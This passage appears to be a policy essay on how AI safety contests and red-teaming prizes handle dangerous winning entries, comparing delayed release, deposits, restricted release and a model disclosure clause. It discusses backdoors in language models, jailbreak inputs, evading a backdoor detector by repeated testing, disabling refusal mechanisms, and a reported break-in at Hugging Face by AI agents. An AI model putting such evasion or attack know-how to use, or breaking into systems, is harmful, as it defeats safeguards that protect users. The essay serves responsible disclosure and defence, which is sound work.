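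Openness made sense for this model, because OpenAI could not repair copies that people had already downloaded, and companies running those copies needed to know the weaknesses. But the judges gave up to ten points each for the severity of the harm and the number of people it could affect, with optional credit for code that others could easily run. The most dangerous findings with the most usable code were therefore the most likely to win. Publishing an attack on an open model can also expose a closed one. Durner reports that one finding presented at the workshop worked on o4-mini, a commercial model whose weights OpenAI had not released.

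The Trojan Detection Challenge, an academic contest, published its results with less risk. A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off in a model. In 2022, contestants in one track built networks with trojans, and the networks hardest to detect won, according to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022). The organisers then used the winning method to make the networks for the final round of the detection track.

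The 2023 edition used language models. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) describes one track for finding the triggers of thousands of trojans and another for making a model behave in ways its training was meant to prevent. In the second track, automatic scores selected ten teams and manual scores decided the prizes, according to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023). Entries closed on 6 November, and Mazeika (2023), in *TDC 2023 Update*, announced that the first-place teams would describe their methods at a workshop on 16 December. The organisers' public *Starter Kit for TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* lets anyone test a new method on the contest's hidden data. Publishing the trojan results was fairly safe because the organisers had planted the trojans.

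| | What the organisers share | With whom | When | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pwn2Own, October 2026** | Flaws and techniques | The affected company, then the public in less detail | Company: after the demonstration. Public: after a fix or a missed deadline | $20,000–$300,000 per target |
| **OpenAI biology bounty, July 2026** | Nothing publicly | OpenAI receives the findings | No public date | $50,000 for full success |
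| **gpt-oss-20b challenge, 2025** | Findings and write-ups | Everyone | After entries close | $50,000 to each of ten winners |
| **Trojan Detection Challenge, 2023** | Winners' methods and hidden test data | Workshop audience; everyone | Methods: about six weeks after entries close | Prizes for the top teams |

### Delayed release

With a delayed release, the sponsor gives the winning method to people who can fix the problem, then publishes it on a fixed date. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* allows a company 90 days to patch a flaw and its users another 30 to install the patch. If the company produces no patch, Google publishes the details on day 90. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets only seven days, since secrecy no longer protects users much.

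A fixed date also puts pressure on the company. The Zero Day Initiative says cutting its limit from 180 days to 120 helped reduce the time companies took to fix flaws, though some may have been getting faster anyway.

Delaying release achieves little when nobody can fix the flaw. If an input defeats an open-weight model, old copies will be just as vulnerable in 120 days. If it defeats ten companies' models, all ten have to fix the problem, and the sponsor should wait for the slowest. The sponsor might then keep extending the deadline indefinitely, so each extension should require a new reason and a new date.

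### Deposit with a trusted body

A team could also give its complete entry to a body that neither it nor the sponsor controls, such as a university or a government institute. The body would store the entry, let approved researchers examine it, and publish it once the agreed conditions were met. AIxCC had a simpler arrangement without an independent body, in which DARPA, the sponsor, held the finalists' code and could publish it.

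A deposit can protect a team's claim to a discovery. The body publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that a computer calculates from its contents. Nobody can rebuild the file from the fingerprint, but changing a single character in the file produces a different fingerprint. The team can later show exactly what it had on the date the fingerprint was published. If the file contains only a short prompt, somebody could guess the prompt and check the guess against the fingerprint, so the team should add a long string of random characters to the file before depositing it.

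Someone has to pay for secure storage and qualified staff for as long as the secrecy lasts, which may be for years after the contest ends. A deposit also does little good unless someone has a duty to review it, because the sponsor can otherwise forget about the entry and the public may never learn what the prize paid for.

### Publishing the method without the weights or attack data

A team can explain what it did and withhold the part that an attacker could use immediately. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss-120b. Before releasing the model, it trained versions that would not refuse requests, using biology and hacking data, to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. It published a paper on the tests but released only the weights of the ordinary models.

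Withholding part of a winning entry fails if that part is easy to rebuild. The sponsor could test this by giving the shortened version to a capable team with an AI coding agent and asking the team to reproduce the missing part. If the team succeeds in two days, there is little point in withholding it. The sponsor has better grounds for publishing the shortened version if the team is still stuck after a month.

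A sponsor that withholds the successful prompts from a red-teaming contest should still publish the instructions it gave testers, unless those are also dangerous. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some researchers published their full instructions, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and others never described them. In their own simulations, Feffer and colleagues found that features of the instructions, such as length and the use of examples, predicted how often attacks succeeded. They conclude that results are "uninterpretable" without the instructions.

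### Restricted release

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-known recent precedent for restricted release. In April 2026 the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

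The selected organisations therefore had a head start of about two months, which is short compared with the time many organisations take to install a patch. How much the model helped them is also unclear. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, whereas attackers also need to exploit them, so the restriction may have hindered attackers more than it helped defenders.

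A contest sponsor could adapt this arrangement by running the winning program itself. Sending the program to fifty companies wouldn't work, because any of them could leak it. Instead, a hospital software company would submit its code and receive a list of the flaws the program found, but not the program itself. The sponsor would have to pay for the computing, and companies would have to trust it with their code.

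Sometimes the sponsor can share a defence without sharing the attack. Trend Micro sends its customers filters that block attacks on flaws reported to the Zero Day Initiative before a patch exists. It encrypts the filters and describes them only in general terms, so that nobody can work out the flaws from them. A safety contest could distribute a filter for a dangerous input in the same way. Trend Micro's filters give paying customers an advantage over everyone else. That is harder to justify for a publicly funded contest, which should therefore offer its filters free.

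### Separate open and closed tracks

A contest can also have an open track, where winners must publish, and a closed track, where they must not. OpenAI did something similar in August 2025, when it both ran the public gpt-oss-20b challenge and took applications for the private GPT-5 biology bounty. Separate tracks are easy to administer because nobody has to judge each entry's danger individually.

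However, a team chooses its track before it knows what it will find. A team on the open track might set out to study dishonest answers and discover an input that also gets a model to help with weapons. Unequal prizes can make this worse. If the open track pays $50,000 and the closed one $25,000, a team that reports the danger and switches tracks loses half its prize. The sponsor should offer the same amount in both and let reviewers move an entry from one track to the other.

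A closed track also needs enough places for entrants. Pwn2Own ran out of places in May 2026 for the first time in its 19 years, and rejected researchers disclosed elsewhere the flaws they had found, in revenge, according to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026). The October rules still limited the contest to 80 registrations and required most contestants to have already earned at least $15,000 from the Zero Day Initiative. A safety contest should accept dangerous findings from people who missed the deadline or failed to qualify, though it doesn't have to pay them all.

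The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge suggests a way to use findings from a closed track. An organiser could keep a winning evasion method private and give contestants in the detection track only the networks made with it. Contestants might learn something about the method from the networks, but less than they would from its code.

### Review with full payment

The remaining option is to require publication by default, let reviewers waive it, and pay the same prize either way. A team that notices a danger in its own work can then report it without losing money. The cost is manageable because only likely winners need a review. If three reviewers spend two days on each of ten entries, at an assumed $1,000 a day per reviewer, the reviews cost $60,000, or 12% of a $500,000 prize fund.

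But full payment gives a start-up with a valuable secret an incentive to exaggerate the danger. The sponsor can weaken that incentive by forbidding the team to sell or use the method while the restriction lasts. Some start-ups would probably stay away, but many of them would have refused to publish anyway.

### A model clause

The clause below combines a review with a delay and a deposit. The sponsor would replace the letters with names.

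1. Each winner will publish its code, weights, data and a written description within 30 days of the results, under an open-source licence, except for any part that the reviewers restrict.
2. The reviewers are A, B and C. The sponsor employs at most one of them, and none of them may compete. The sponsor will announce their names, and any payments it has made to them, before entries open.
3. The reviewers may restrict a part only if at least two of them conclude that publishing it would make serious harm substantially easier than it already is, and that this outweighs the benefit to defenders and researchers. Embarrassment to the sponsor and commercial value to the winner are not grounds for restriction.
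4. The reviewers will decide within 21 days of the results and give the winner their reasons in writing. If they miss this deadline, the winner will publish.
5. A restriction lasts 120 days. The reviewers may renew it only by a new vote, with new written reasons. It ends at once if somebody else publishes substantially the same material.
6. The winner will deposit any restricted part with D, and will not sell or use it while the restriction lasts. The reviewers may share it with people who can repair the problem.
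7. The sponsor will pay the full prize within 45 days of the results, whatever the reviewers decide. It will announce the winner's name and the existence of any restriction.

The test in paragraph 3 is too general to use alone. Before entries open, the sponsor should add examples from the contest's subject, with the decision it would expect in each case. A biology contest might contrast harmless questions about laboratory hygiene with step-by-step help growing a dangerous pathogen. Contestants could then tell roughly how the reviewers would treat their work.

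Paragraph 4 makes publication the default when the reviewers are late, so that a sponsor cannot keep a result secret by stalling. This is sensible for most contests, but too dangerous for a contest about biological weapons, because nobody can undo publication. In such a contest, the restriction should apply until the reviewers decide, and a replacement panel should take over if they are more than a month late.

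Paragraph 5 also needs the part about other publications. Without it, if a rival released the same method in week three, the winner would have to stay silent for three more months while the rival took the credit.

### Applying the clause to three entries

The first example is an interpretability tool that shows which parts of a model's network contribute to an answer. An attacker might use it to find the parts responsible for refusing dangerous requests, and then disable them. But retraining can already remove a model's safeguards, so the tool makes removing them only slightly easier, and researchers could use it on many models. The reviewers should let the winner publish everything unless the documentation includes something like the trigger for a backdoor in a product that people are using, in which case they could restrict that detail alone.

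A backdoor detector is harder to judge. If a model-sharing platform uses it to check uploads, an attacker with a private copy can keep testing backdoored models until one passes, as with the detector for fake news articles. Without a copy, the attacker has to upload each attempt and may lose the account after the first.

Keeping the detector secret is most useful for checking models already on a platform, because their makers could not have prepared for it. If a platform is ready to run these checks, and people rely on its models for important work, the reviewers could let the winner publish the method and code but restrict access to the trained detector for 120 days. If no platform has agreed to use the detector, a delay protects nobody, so the winner should publish everything.

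Organisers can still keep some test data private to assess later detectors fairly. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest on finding backdoors in five language models. The organisers published 42,500 examples for developing and checking methods, but kept 2,300 private for the final ranking.

The third entry is a set of 200 inputs that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. Suppose 180 of them produce insults and 20 produce usable help with a biological weapon. The 180 don't meet the test of serious harm, so the winner can publish them unless they reveal how to write the other 20. If all 200 rely on the same trick, the reviewers should restrict the whole set. The winner can still publish the number of inputs, how often they worked and the instructions for the exercise.

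The reviewers should send the 20 dangerous inputs to the chatbot's developer on the day they confirm them, and try them on other companies' models. If the developer hosts the model and repairs it, and no other model is vulnerable, the inputs may be safe to publish after 120 days. If the model is open-weight, the reviewers will probably have to renew the restriction many times. The team receives its full prize in every case.

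### Objections

A company that sponsors a contest on its own product may use the review to hide bad news. Paragraph 3 forbids this, but the sponsor chooses the reviewers, who may hope to work for it again. The Zero Day Initiative offers useful precedents. It promises never to keep a flaw quiet because a company would prefer not to fix it, and plans to publish a summary of its communications with such companies. It also keeps a public list of flaws awaiting disclosure, with the company's name and the date of notification but no technical details. A contest could keep a similar list of restricted results, so that a journalist could notice if a company's name stayed on it for two years and ask why.

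Outside reviewers also need the power to decide. OpenAI asked the independent evaluation group METR to comment on its gpt-oss safety tests. According to METR (2025), OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting the others. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent recommendations. The review probably improved the tests, and METR could publish its own account, but OpenAI chose which advice to follow. Under the model clause, the sponsor would have to accept the reviewers' vote.

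Academics have a different complaint, which is that doctoral students need publications and four months is long enough in AI research for somebody else to publish a similar result. Prize money doesn't make up for a missing thesis chapter. A contest can at least give public credit, as the gpt-oss-20b challenge did. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from a German research centre, names Shuo Chen, whose team was among the top 20 of more than 600. A winner whose result is restricted could cite a similar ranking in a job application, publish a paper with the dangerous part removed, and use the fingerprint from the deposit to show when the work was complete. A student whose whole result stays restricted would still lose something, and organisers should tell students this before they enter.

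Reviewers will sometimes be wrong, and a panel reduces the errors less than one might hope. If each of three reviewers independently misjudges 20% of entries, a majority vote is wrong in

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

of cases. In practice, reviewers with similar backgrounds tend to make the same mistakes, so the true rate would lie somewhere between 10.4% and 20%. A sponsor that is especially worried about publishing something dangerous could require all three to agree before publication. On the same assumptions, they would then publish only 0.8% of the dangerous entries, but withhold 48.8% of the harmless ones. That might be acceptable for work on pathogens but would ruin most other contests. The 120-day limit helps with either rule, because the reviewers have to look again at anything they withheld by mistake.

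Restricted results can leak. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, even though hosting models and data is the company's main business. A small university office holding a collection of dangerous prompts might be much easier to break into. It should keep the prompts encrypted on a computer with no internet connection and give reviewers access only in person. If the developer has confirmed an attack and nobody needs it for further repairs, it may be safest to delete the attack and keep only its fingerprint, though later researchers would then be unable to check it. The sponsor should also prepare a public warning and any available filters in advance, so that if a leak happens, defenders who were not on the approved list can have them the same day.
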